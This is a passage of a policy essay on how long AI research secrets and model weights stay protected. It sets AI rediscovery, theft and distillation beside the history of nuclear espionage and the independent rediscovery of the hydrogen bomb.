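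Mertens and colleagues report an even steeper fall in the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15 per cent, after adjusting for guesswork. It fell 50-fold in about two years among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold among all developers. These numbers probably exaggerate what an outsider could do from scratch. The low-compute model behind the 50-fold figure is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left. Its compute figure appears to leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

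That shortcut required access to a larger model. Open-weight models give everyone a starting point, so each release reduces the number of chips later developers need. A government that restricts chips but allows developers to publish weights therefore weakens its own restriction.

### Running a finished model

Using a finished model takes far fewer resources than making one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. An internet connection of one gigabit per second would transfer it in a little over two hours.

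Running the model takes substantial hardware, because all the weights should fit in the chips' memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has just enough room. At the chip prices Denain and Wu assumed, the server would rent for $12 to $24 an hour. A training cluster of 100,000 chips has over 12,000 times as many chips as this server.

Once somebody has published or stolen a model's weights, export controls on chips offer little protection against a criminal who wants help with a single attack, because one copy on a rented server is enough. The controls still matter if the user wants many copies, for example to do AI research, because a country with few chips could run only a small number.

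Somebody who gets dangerous advice about biology still needs laboratory skill and probably has to order some DNA. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in favour of mandatory screening of such orders, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed, perhaps for this reason. A hacker doesn't need to order materials or set up a laboratory. If a model finds a flaw in software and writes working code to exploit it, the attacker can use the code immediately, and the main remaining protection is for the software's owner to repair the flaw first.

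## How long secrets last before others rediscover them

When using an idea requires no scarce resources, withholding it protects people only until someone else discovers it. How long that takes depends mostly on how many other people are looking and how hard the idea is to find.

### A simple model

Suppose that N groups are capable of making a finding. Each has a steady chance of making it independently, at a rate of r per year, and leaks occur at a rate of m per year. The probability that one group still hasn't found it after t years is exp(−rt). Multiplying this across all N groups, and then by the chance exp(−mt) that nothing has leaked, gives the probability that the secret survives:

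P(t) = exp(−(Nr + m)t)

On average, the secret lasts 1/(Nr + m) years.

If r = 0.1, a group working alone would need ten years on average to find the secret. Without leaks, a secret that five groups could find would last two years on average, and one that thirty groups could find would last four months. The chance of a secret lasting a full year is 61 per cent with five groups and 5 per cent with thirty.

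If leaks also occur once every two years on average (m = 0.5), the expected time before others learn the secret falls from two years to one with five groups, but only from four months to about three and a half with thirty. Preventing leaks is therefore very valuable when few people could find the secret, but nearly pointless when everybody is about to find it anyway.

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows r for a real AI technique. The formula also treats the groups as independent, but they read the same papers and get stuck on the same problems. If half of all secrets were easy (r = 0.19) and half were hard (r = 0.01), the average rate would still be 0.1, but thirty groups would take 21 months on average instead of four, because the hard secrets would last more than three years. A secret that has already survived for a while is more likely to be one of the hard ones.

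In the model, a secret is also lost as soon as any one group finds it. If only one particular rival matters, and the other finders keep quiet, N is one and the expected wait is ten years.

### Five countries and one idea

The hydrogen bomb is a good historical case because five countries arrived at the same basic idea of staging, in which a fission bomb compresses and ignites a separate fusion stage. The first Soviet fission bomb is poor evidence about rediscovery because it was largely a copy of an American one. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) dates Teller and Ulam's breakthrough on staging to the spring of 1951.

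| Country | Had the idea | First test of a staged bomb |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Spring 1951 | 1 November 1952 |
| Soviet Union | Early 1954 | 22 November 1955 |
| Britain | Late 1955 or after (uncertain) | 1957 |
| China | Autumn 1965 | 28 December 1966 |
| France | April 1967 | 24 August 1968 |

The British test date is the least certain. Some histories give 15 May 1957, but press reports from that year don't help much in checking it. On Saturday 1 June the *Manchester Guardian* carried an account of a British test, supposedly sent by reporters on a ship in the Pacific. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, points out that the test had taken place the day before, and that an eyewitness story could not have appeared until Monday.

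The dispute over whether spying helped the Soviet Union design a hydrogen bomb began before it had a successful design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed in 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union. Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division during the war, argued in 1952 that Fuchs could only have misled the Soviets about hydrogen bombs, because he had last seen the American work in 1946 and every important point of that work had proved wrong by the end of 1950. Teller replied that someone could have reached the successful design by modifying the early ideas. Wellerstein and Geist note that the dispute was partly political, because if Teller was right, the people who had resisted his programme after the war might have squandered an American lead.

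Russian archives mostly support Bethe's account of Fuchs. The weapons physicist German Goncharov, who worked from them, concludes in *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996) that spying helped early Soviet work but that Soviet scientists developed many of the important ideas themselves. Holloway adds in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Fuchs passed on more than he admitted, including an idea that later became central to the staged bomb, but that neither side understood at the time why it mattered. Soviet physicists kept trying to make an unworkable American design work until early 1954.

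Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, suspected that the Americans had given away the idea for the hydrogen bomb by testing it. Fallout contains clues to how a bomb worked, and Bethe told them that competent Soviet scientists could have found the essential clue in debris from the 1952 test. He thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to do so, which was the time between that test and their own. Hirsch and Mathews said they did not know whether the Soviets had actually used the fallout.

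Six years later, Goncharov published evidence that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the American test. I'd trust that evidence over an inference from timing, although Goncharov worked for the Soviet weapons laboratory and foreign scholars can't see the archive. According to Holloway, the test did make the Soviet programme more urgent, so it may have sped up the discovery without revealing anything about the design.

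Wellerstein and Geist offer another explanation. They think the Soviet Union's own hydrogen bomb design, tested in August 1953, was crucial in leading Soviet physicists to the staged design about a year later. American experts tended to dismiss the earlier design as a dead end. Even the physicists involved found it hard to decide who had thought of staging first.

Fallout is a more convincing explanation for Britain. Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had learned the key idea by analysing debris from the 1955 Soviet test. The United States had given them the debris because it wanted their opinion.

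### How China and France got there

Bethe called China's rapid success with the hydrogen bomb "a puzzle to which I have no solution". *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) reconstructs it from Chinese memoirs and other recent publications. A group of physicists started on hydrogen bomb theory in December 1960. When the programme later stalled, researchers obtained special permission to borrow the Beijing library's foreign newspapers, including every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945. They found only a sentence crediting the hydrogen bomb to a "brilliant idea" of Teller's.

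In the autumn of 1965, more than 50 researchers went to Shanghai to use a computer. One of them typed in a wrong number, and the calculation showed a very large explosion. The result was a mistake, but it suggested where to look, and the physicist Yu Min had worked out the staged design by early November. Zhang concludes that China did this without foreign help. The participants had an obvious reason to remember it that way, but their accounts describe years of failed designs, which makes it seem unlikely that someone secretly gave them the answer.

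France took longer, although it had tested a fission bomb more than four years before China did. The physicist Pierre Billaud, who ran the French weapon-design centre until 1966, blames the defence ministry, which refused to pay for hydrogen bomb research. President de Gaulle took little interest until he realised that China might develop a hydrogen bomb first. In January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968. Michel Carayol, one of the centre's scientists, found the staged design in April 1967. He described it in an unclassified note so short and modest that hardly anybody pursued the idea.

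That September a senior British weapons scientist, William Cook, passed the French a brief technical hint, probably with his government's approval. It confirmed that Carayol was right, and within two days the French redirected their whole test schedule. Billaud estimates that the hint saved "one or two months", since Carayol's design was already due for testing alongside two others. As a participant, Billaud may be inclined to play down foreign help. But the French would have struggled to interpret the hint, or even to trust it, if they had not already had the design.

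The Americans discovered a workable hydrogen bomb design through what Hans Bethe called "a series of accidents", and in 1952 he thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Russians took a similar course. The best available evidence suggests that the Soviet Union, China and France each found the idea independently, by different routes. Scientists who remember how much their own discovery depended on luck may easily overestimate how long others will take to make it.

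It was over 14 years before China had the idea and about 16 before France did. Yet China needed less than five years once it had a group working on the theory, and France needed about 15 months after de Gaulle made it a priority. In the model, that gives an r of at least 0.2 for a determined national programme, although the estimate is biased upwards because it leaves out any country that tried and failed. The secret lasted mainly because N was tiny, as hardly anyone was looking for the idea or could have used it.

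### How far behind are open-weight models?

No comparable history exists for AI techniques, so people often use a substitute, the time it takes open-weight models to match the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated this lag using an index that combines scores on many tests. It compared the dates when closed and open models first reached each level of performance, and counted two scores as a match if the difference between them was not statistically significant. Since January 2023 the lag had averaged about 3.5 months (90 per cent interval 1.1 to 5.3), and at one point it was zero.

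In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the leading model by four months on average. For each day of the year, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. If it had required the open model to score strictly higher, the estimate would have been six months. The apparent increase from three months may mean very little, because the earlier estimate had a wide interval and the method changed.

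Open models appear to lag further behind closed models on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. The recent lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

Developers of open models may be training, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. If so, the private figure is closer to the truth. But that figure may still be too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can slightly lower the models' scores. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in one of the private benchmarks, which may raise its models' scores.

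A model's hacking skill matters more for security than its average performance across all tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025.

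CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By October 2026 Z.ai had a successor, GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put six to seven months behind in cyber skills.

These studies differ on whether the lag is growing. AISI found it shrinking in cybersecurity, while the 17-benchmark comparison found it growing since January 2025. All of them can measure only gaps that have already closed, so AISI's result, for example, can't show how long open developers will take to match the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

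### Why a lag is not a shelf life

These figures measure when a rival matches a model's performance, not when the rival learns how the developer achieved it, so they do not measure how long an AI secret lasts.

A rival may know a secret technique and still lag behind because it lacks chips or because training takes months. This delay makes the secret seem to have lasted longer than it did.

The lag can also understate how long a secret lasts. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation without knowing how the developer trained it, or may get similar results with a different technique. The rival would then have caught up without learning the secret.

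Companies also keep models to themselves before releasing them. If a company finds a technique in January and releases a model that uses it in September, and an open model matches that model the following January, the measured lag is four months but the secret has lasted a year. The first rival to find the technique may also be another closed developer, which wouldn't show up in a comparison with open-weight models.

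An average lag also hides differences between techniques. Thousands of people can try an idea that works on a small model and a few rented chips, but perhaps half a dozen companies could find a technique that shows its value only in the largest training runs. Under the model above, the second kind of secret should last much longer, so a government or company that could protect only a few secrets would do best to choose that kind.

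### From o1 to R1

A single technique gives a cleaner comparison. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, without explaining how it had trained the model. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that passed several of the same score thresholds. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4.3 months and finds that the general gap between open and closed models was smallest around then.

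According to one secondhand account, OpenAI had the improvements behind o1 for some time before it released the model. Its staff believed that the other leading companies had worked out something similar, but those companies were well behind. If this is right, secrecy held surprisingly well until the release, even though the press had reported that OpenAI was working on something of the kind.

In September, outsiders could use the model for the first time and see how good the results were. They had clues to how it worked and, perhaps more importantly, a reason to put people and chips into finding out. The rate r is low while rivals doubt that an idea is worth pursuing, and it jumps when someone demonstrates that it is. If OpenAI had the technique for six months before the preview, the full shelf life was about ten months, most of it before the demonstration.

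This account is weak evidence because it comes from an unnamed source. No one outside the two companies knows how closely R1's training resembled o1's, or how far DeepSeek had got before it saw o1. But the pattern is plausible and resembles France's sudden progress once de Gaulle cared about the result.

Nuclear officials sometimes guarded information that outsiders already had. OpenAI's staff reportedly made the opposite mistake, assuming that outsiders already knew one of the company's secrets. A company that thinks others have rediscovered its secret has little reason to delay a release, and the release may start a race that the company thought was already under way.

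### When everyone can ask the same AI

In 2026, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, two professors in California, submitted a paper solving a problem in quantum cryptography. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted a paper solving the same problem 3 hours and 18 minutes later. The problem concerned a way of encrypting a message so that nobody can split it into two usable copies. Both papers credited their core ideas to the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*.

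The near tie is less of a coincidence given that Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same talk about two weeks earlier, and that the model was newly released. Ragavan checked the model's progress every two hours and redirected it, while the professors ran it inside a system built to propose and criticise solutions. The problem was probably also close to being solved, because other researchers had already published essentially the scheme that the professors' system first produced, leaving the proof that it was secure enough.

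Still, Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years before and failed. With the model, he had a proof within about two weeks. Ananth says that when someone mentions an open problem, people now first check whether GPT can solve it. Using models this way raises both r for each group and N, since people who could never have solved the problem alone can now try.

Relying on the same AI model also makes rediscoveries much more correlated. Thirty groups using one model are no longer making thirty independent attempts. If the model can find the answer, they may all have it within days. Otherwise, the secret would tend to last until the next major release.

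One case can't establish that this is happening generally, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect on AI secrets than on mathematics. The two teams knew exactly what to ask, but a rival may not know that there is a secret training technique to look for. A computer or a competent reader can check a proof at little expense, whereas a promising training method has to be tested, sometimes on thousands of chips. An AI model can suggest experiments faster than a small company can afford to run them.

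AI should most shorten how long insights stay secret when they take few resources to test. Suppose a developer finds such an insight by asking its best unreleased model. Competitors could find it too once they have an equally good model and think to ask. If they have to wait for an open-weight model, current lags suggest they will get one roughly four to ten months after the developer's model goes on sale. But if the developer sells access to its model without restricting such questions, competitors can start asking the day it goes on sale.

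## What Soviet atomic espionage gained, and what stolen AI research would gain

A rival that doesn't want to wait for rediscovery can try to steal the research. Soviet spies stole a great deal from the Manhattan Project. Historians now know fairly well what the spies took, but still disagree about how much time the theft saved.

### What the spies took

The two most important spies were physicists at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain and joined the laboratory with the British mission. Ted Hall, an American communist, volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union at 19. Assadi's study *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's employees, yet they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

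The most valuable information the Soviets obtained was the design of the plutonium bomb. According to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, a detailed plan reached Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet bomb project, in October 1945. Two spies, Fuchs and Hall, each gave the Soviets this design and also reported on ways of enriching uranium. Russell McNutt supplied plans of the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, and Alan Nunn May sent information about a Canadian reactor, along with a tiny sample of uranium-235.

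Security officers at Los Alamos listened to phone calls and read the mail, but they didn't catch a single spy there (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015).

### Trusting stolen material and using it

For years the Soviet leadership made little use of the intelligence it had. In October 1941 an agent in London supplied a secret British report that concluded a bomb was feasible, but the leadership did nothing with it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Beria suspected a trap. Stalin started a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

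Beria didn't trust his own scientists either. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*, the historian describes Beria asking a physicist how he could be sure that a piece of metal was plutonium. The physicist told him to feel how warm it was, and Beria replied that somebody could have heated it.

A second copy of the bomb design was useful even if it contained nothing new, because a single report might have been American disinformation and the project's leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. Hall and Fuchs used different couriers, so the FBI would have had to plant the same false design through two separate channels to fool Moscow.

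The Soviets also needed people who could understand the reports. Their physicists had studied chain reactions before the war, and two of them had calculated, without stolen data, that a bomb would need only a small amount of fissile material. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could therefore recognise good work. He wasn't allowed to tell most of his colleagues where it came from, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. His colleagues then repeated much of the research themselves.

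### How much time it saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. Holloway's best estimate is that spying saved two to three years, and that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. He bases this on the strength of Soviet physics and engineering, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). Assadi finds the figure believable but calls it a subjective guess, because Holloway didn't model the Soviet timetable.

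Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave a lower figure in November 1950. The Wanganui Chronicle's *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY* (1950) reports his view that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. His reason was that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and Fuchs was as well informed as any of them. Dean was well placed to judge what Fuchs knew, but he was not well placed to judge how far Soviet scientists would have got without him.

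*Catching Fuchs*, a History Today book review by the former British ambassador Rodric Braithwaite, cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. Like Dean's, it covers Fuchs alone, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Holloway's figure for all the spies together. Braithwaite also mentions that in 1946, before Fuchs was caught, the CIA predicted that the Soviets might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Holloway's dates fall in the middle of that range.

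The historian Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, because the Soviets checked and adapted the stolen data so laboriously, but he accepts that it "surely saved much uncertainty". Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to quantify, for much the same reason. Assadi replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one.

But designing the bomb may not have been what delayed it. Beria had the stolen design almost four years before the first Soviet test, and the Soviets spent much of that time finding uranium and producing plutonium. Their designers might have worked out their own design in the meantime, as Los Alamos had in little more than two years.

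The best reason to think that spying did save time is that Fuchs warned the Soviets about a property of plutonium that rules out the simpler of the two American bomb designs. Soviet physicists had no plutonium samples in which to discover this themselves. Without the warning, they might have learned of the problem only once their own reactors were running, with most of the design work still to do. They could have switched to a uranium bomb, for which the simpler design works, but they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway's dates look reasonable on either route.

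Finding uranium could save the Soviet project as much time as spying. In 1945 a Soviet team found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this brought forward the first Soviet experimental reactor by a year. In 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it.

Braithwaite thinks gaining a year or two hardly mattered in a confrontation that lasted decades, but Assadi thinks it may have mattered a great deal because of Korea. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion in 1948 and agreed in 1950, partly because he expected Soviet nuclear weapons to deter the Americans. If so, spying might have affected when the war began even if it only reduced Soviet uncertainty and saved no time. But by then American troops had left South Korea and the Communists had won in China, so Stalin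 had other reasons to change his mind.

### A design, a product and a technique

By supplying the Soviets with a plutonium bomb design, the spies weakened a control on materials. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore. The poorer ore left to the Soviets was good enough for making plutonium, but enriching it for a uranium bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Assadi suggests that restrictions on information and on chips could support each other in the same way. A country short of chips has a particularly strong reason to steal techniques for using them efficiently.

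How AI theft compares with Soviet atomic espionage depends on what the thief takes. A bomb design is useless without plutonium, whereas stolen model weights are a finished product that needs only a server. The thief can also check the weights easily by running the model, while Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, worried that the intelligence his spies supplied was disinformation.

Algorithmic insights fall between the two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before it was published could have made every later model more helpful, but would not have had a model to use. To benefit, the thief would have needed chips, data and competent engineers, just as the Soviets needed reactors and physicists.

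A criminal group with one rented server should therefore want weights, and could do little with a training method except sell it. A country with large data centres and good researchers would probably gain more from insights, because they would still be useful after stolen weights became obsolete. A rich company with inexperienced staff might find weights more useful than a method it couldn't get to work.

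The two kinds of theft overlap. Some of the developer's techniques are visible in the weights. A stolen model that could do AI research, which was Aschenbrenner's worry, could also produce new insights.

Stolen insights are harder to check than stolen weights. If a technique works only in a large training run, testing a false or incomplete description of it could waste a fortune. A second source would be as useful in that case as it was to the Soviets.

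Assadi expects spying to matter most if AI advances through a few compact ideas, and less if it advances mainly through scale. If scale still explains most of the progress at the frontier, stealing any single idea would not help a lagging country as much as the plutonium design helped the Soviet Union. Spies could still take detailed engineering knowledge, such as how to keep a very large cluster of chips working, but they would find it much harder to steal a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running. The lagging country could bring the researcher over too, although Moscow never fully trusted the spies who moved there.

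Theft also saves less time when rivals would soon rediscover the method themselves. The dates for OpenAI's o1 are uncertain, but if they are right, a rival that stole the method on the day OpenAI found it would have gained at most about ten months. That is much less than Holloway's estimate of the time espionage saved the Soviets on the bomb, but AI developers make a lot of progress in ten months.

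### What it would take to stop the theft

RAND published a framework for protecting model weights in 2024 and extended it to insights in July 2026. It defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. The later report lists these measures for insights, on top of the ones for weights:

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Typical added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
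| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Monitoring of important devices |
| 2 | Professional hackers seizing an opportunity | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments and a programme to detect insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated networks, shielded rooms and travel rules |
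| 5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | No remote work, and perhaps housing on site |

(The resources at level 3 describe an outside group. An employee has far less money but already has access.)

A company can keep weights on a few servers and ban them from laptops as early as level 2, but it can't restrict insights this way, because researchers have to use them all day and an outsider might pick one up from a glimpse of a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 methods of attack, six of them specific to insights. Their experts thought even amateurs could exploit several of the 44, such as leaked passwords and careless former employees.

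These ratings come from only 20 specialists, who disagreed about the most expensive measures. Specialists with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered soundproofed and shielded rooms essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted the rooms were worth the cost. Almost everyone agreed that insiders were a primary risk and that compartmentalizing information was essential.

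The Manhattan Project shows how hard it is to compartmentalize research. It limited what each person was told and worked at an isolated site with military guards, but Fuchs still knew nearly everything about the bomb because his job required it. RAND's security level 4 aims to prevent any single employee from having all the insights, which would have limited the damage Fuchs could do. But AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different parts of a project, so keeping those ideas separate would slow the work the company is trying to protect.

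### The Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets is far less impressive than the Soviet operation. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose indictment Aschenbrenner had quoted, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. At the time, he was setting up his own AI company in China.

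In August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. He upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*), compared with the 14 years Fuchs got. Ding is appealing.

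The stolen pages resemble the Oak Ridge plans more than the bomb design because they described infrastructure, and anyone copying it would still have had to get the chips made. Ding seems to have understood that documents weren't enough. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that he told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's system. The Wire China says, in its account of the defence's case, that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the secrets to anybody.

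The case shows that an employee could take a lot of material out of a leading AI company, but not that a rival gained anything from it. It is also weak evidence of what a competent intelligence service could do. The American government didn't identify Fuchs until 1949, after codebreakers deciphered old Soviet messages, and by then the Soviets had the bomb or were about to test it.

### Narrower leads and more hostility

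Assadi argues that people who worry about AI safety should oppose espionage even if they don't care which side wins, because it narrows leads and makes rivals more hostile. The argument relies partly on *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The results support Aschenbrenner's view that a narrow lead is dangerous. In the model, the danger is greater if each team would hate to see the other win.

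In the model by Stafford and colleagues, hostility also increases risk, but a narrower lead can sometimes reduce it, because a team that is hopelessly behind may gamble on an unsafe system as its only chance. Assadi acknowledges this but thinks the added hostility matters more.

A reader of the study also objected that if secrecy were perfect and nobody spied, the leader wouldn't know it was ahead, and might cut corners to guard against a rival that was actually years behind. The reader also pointed out that governments can do things the models leave out, such as attacking the leader.

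Historical evidence is mixed on whether a better-informed rival is less dangerous. Carnegie Quarterly credits Fuchs with letting Moscow know how few atomic bombs the United States had after the war. That knowledge may have made Soviet leaders less afraid of an attack, but it also made it safer for them to take a harder line over Berlin and Eastern Europe.

The evidence on hostility is mixed as well. Assadi suggests that Nunn May's exposure in 1946 may have reduced the chances of international control of atomic energy. But Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans did, so the chances were probably poor anyway.

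Spying makes the victim more hostile only if the victim discovers it, and the reaction does not necessarily depend on how much the thief gained. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States imposed sanctions in October 2026 on five Chinese entities linked to Ding. A more skilful spy might have gone undetected and narrowed the American lead without provoking any reaction.

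## What selling a product reveals

A rival can learn a good deal about an AI model without stealing anything, because the developer sells access to it. The wartime weapons laboratories supplied their bombs to only one army, so Soviet physicists could not buy one to test.

Selling a model reveals that a capability exists, shows users how the model behaves, and gives them its answers. News of the capability reaches even people who never use the model. Users learn what it does well, how long it takes and where it fails, and a competent researcher can sometimes guess from this how the developer trained it. A rival can also save the answers and use them to train its own model. A nuclear test similarly shows that a bomb works, and its fallout holds clues to the design, but a rival can't use the fallout as material for another bomb.

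### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

By 1940 scientists already knew that neutrons split uranium, that a chain reaction might be explosive, and in principle how to separate the isotopes. They didn't know whether anyone could turn this into a usable weapon until the bombing of Hiroshima showed that it was possible. In 1962 the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth called the bombing "the great disclosure" (Smyth, in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*). He thought that after it, any large industrial country with good scientists and engineers could eventually make a bomb.

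Six days after Hiroshima, the American government published a book by Smyth that described how the Manhattan Project had built the atomic bomb. In the preface to the *Smyth Report*, Smyth (1945) argued that citizens are responsible for national policy and "can discharge such responsibilities wisely only if they are informed". General Groves had a different motive. According to *The Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2017), he feared that leaks would gradually destroy the project's secrecy unless the about 500,000 people who had worked on it knew what they could say. They could now discuss anything in the book, and in the foreword Groves threatened severe penalties for disclosing anything else.

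The rules for the book, which officials first drew up in the spring of 1945, allowed facts that scientists already knew or could easily guess, and facts with "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Basic physics mostly passed, while much of the chemistry, metallurgy and bomb engineering did not. Smyth later said he had left out, for example, the nature of the barriers used to enrich uranium at Oak Ridge and the cause of a problem that nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford.

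The first printing mentioned that Hanford had a problem. Officials cut the sentence from the edition that Princeton University Press published that September. In 1948, the American physicist Arnold Kramish reviewed the Russian translation and found the sentence in it. The translators had evidently compared the two editions, and the cut would have shown them which sentence the Americans regretted publishing.

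Historians and participants disagree about how much the book helped. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who says Soviet engineers used it as a guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems and a textbook for thousands of new recruits. It also hinted at which routes might work and, by omission, which probably wouldn't. Groves had concentrated on protecting technical details, but his critics thought the general outline would save the Soviets more time. Gordin thinks the critics were "more right than wrong".

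Smyth doubted that either his book or the spies had mattered much compared with knowing that a bomb was possible. He pointed out that the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb quickly although the United States had published nothing official about one. But he was defending his own book, and Gordin's account of what Soviet engineers did with it is better evidence. The two views are partly compatible, since an outline like his saves time only for someone who has already decided to try to build a bomb.

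An AI company can publish less than Smyth did and still give competitors an outline, because rivals can study the product. OpenAI said little about how it trained o1, but the preview showed competitors what to aim for.

### Nuclear technology for sale

Nuclear technology did eventually get customers. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed what became the Atoms for Peace programme, under which the United States trained foreign engineers, released reactor information and helped other countries acquire research reactors. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, scientists from both sides of the Cold War presented reactor work that their governments had kept secret.

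Some of this help ended up in weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Commerce therefore created hazards in nuclear science too, although a country that bought a reactor didn't get a warhead design with it.

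The case of A. Q. Khan is closer to that of a modern AI company. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a company that enriched uranium for power stations. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which firms made the parts. Pakistan used both in its bomb programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

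Khan, however, got the designs through his job. Urenco's customers bought enriched uranium, and nobody can work out how to build a centrifuge by examining the uranium. An AI company's customers can learn much more from what they buy.

### How distillation works

The most direct way to learn from a commercial model is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

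The developer starts by collecting questions on a subject where the student is weak, such as programming. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It then discards the bad ones, for example by running the code to see whether it works. The student, which has normally been through pre-training already, trains on the questions and answers that remain. For each answer, the training procedure adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

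loss = −Σ log p(wₜ | question, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token given the question and the earlier tokens. A lower loss means the student has become more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The developer then tests the student and asks the teacher more questions about whatever the student still gets wrong.

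The number of examples can be small. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this method appeals to companies short of computing power because they can pay for an expensive answer once and use it repeatedly.

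A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek used Claude, Anthropic's model, to grade answers against a set of criteria. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the student learns from its own attempts as well as from copied answers.

The student acquires only part of the teacher's ability, because it is trained on answers only to the questions somebody asked. The answers don't contain the teacher's weights or a record of how its developer trained it, including failed experiments. The student's developer gets a better model without learning how to make the next one, and has to collect new answers whenever the teacher improves. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting answers from an older one, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new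 model within 24 hours.

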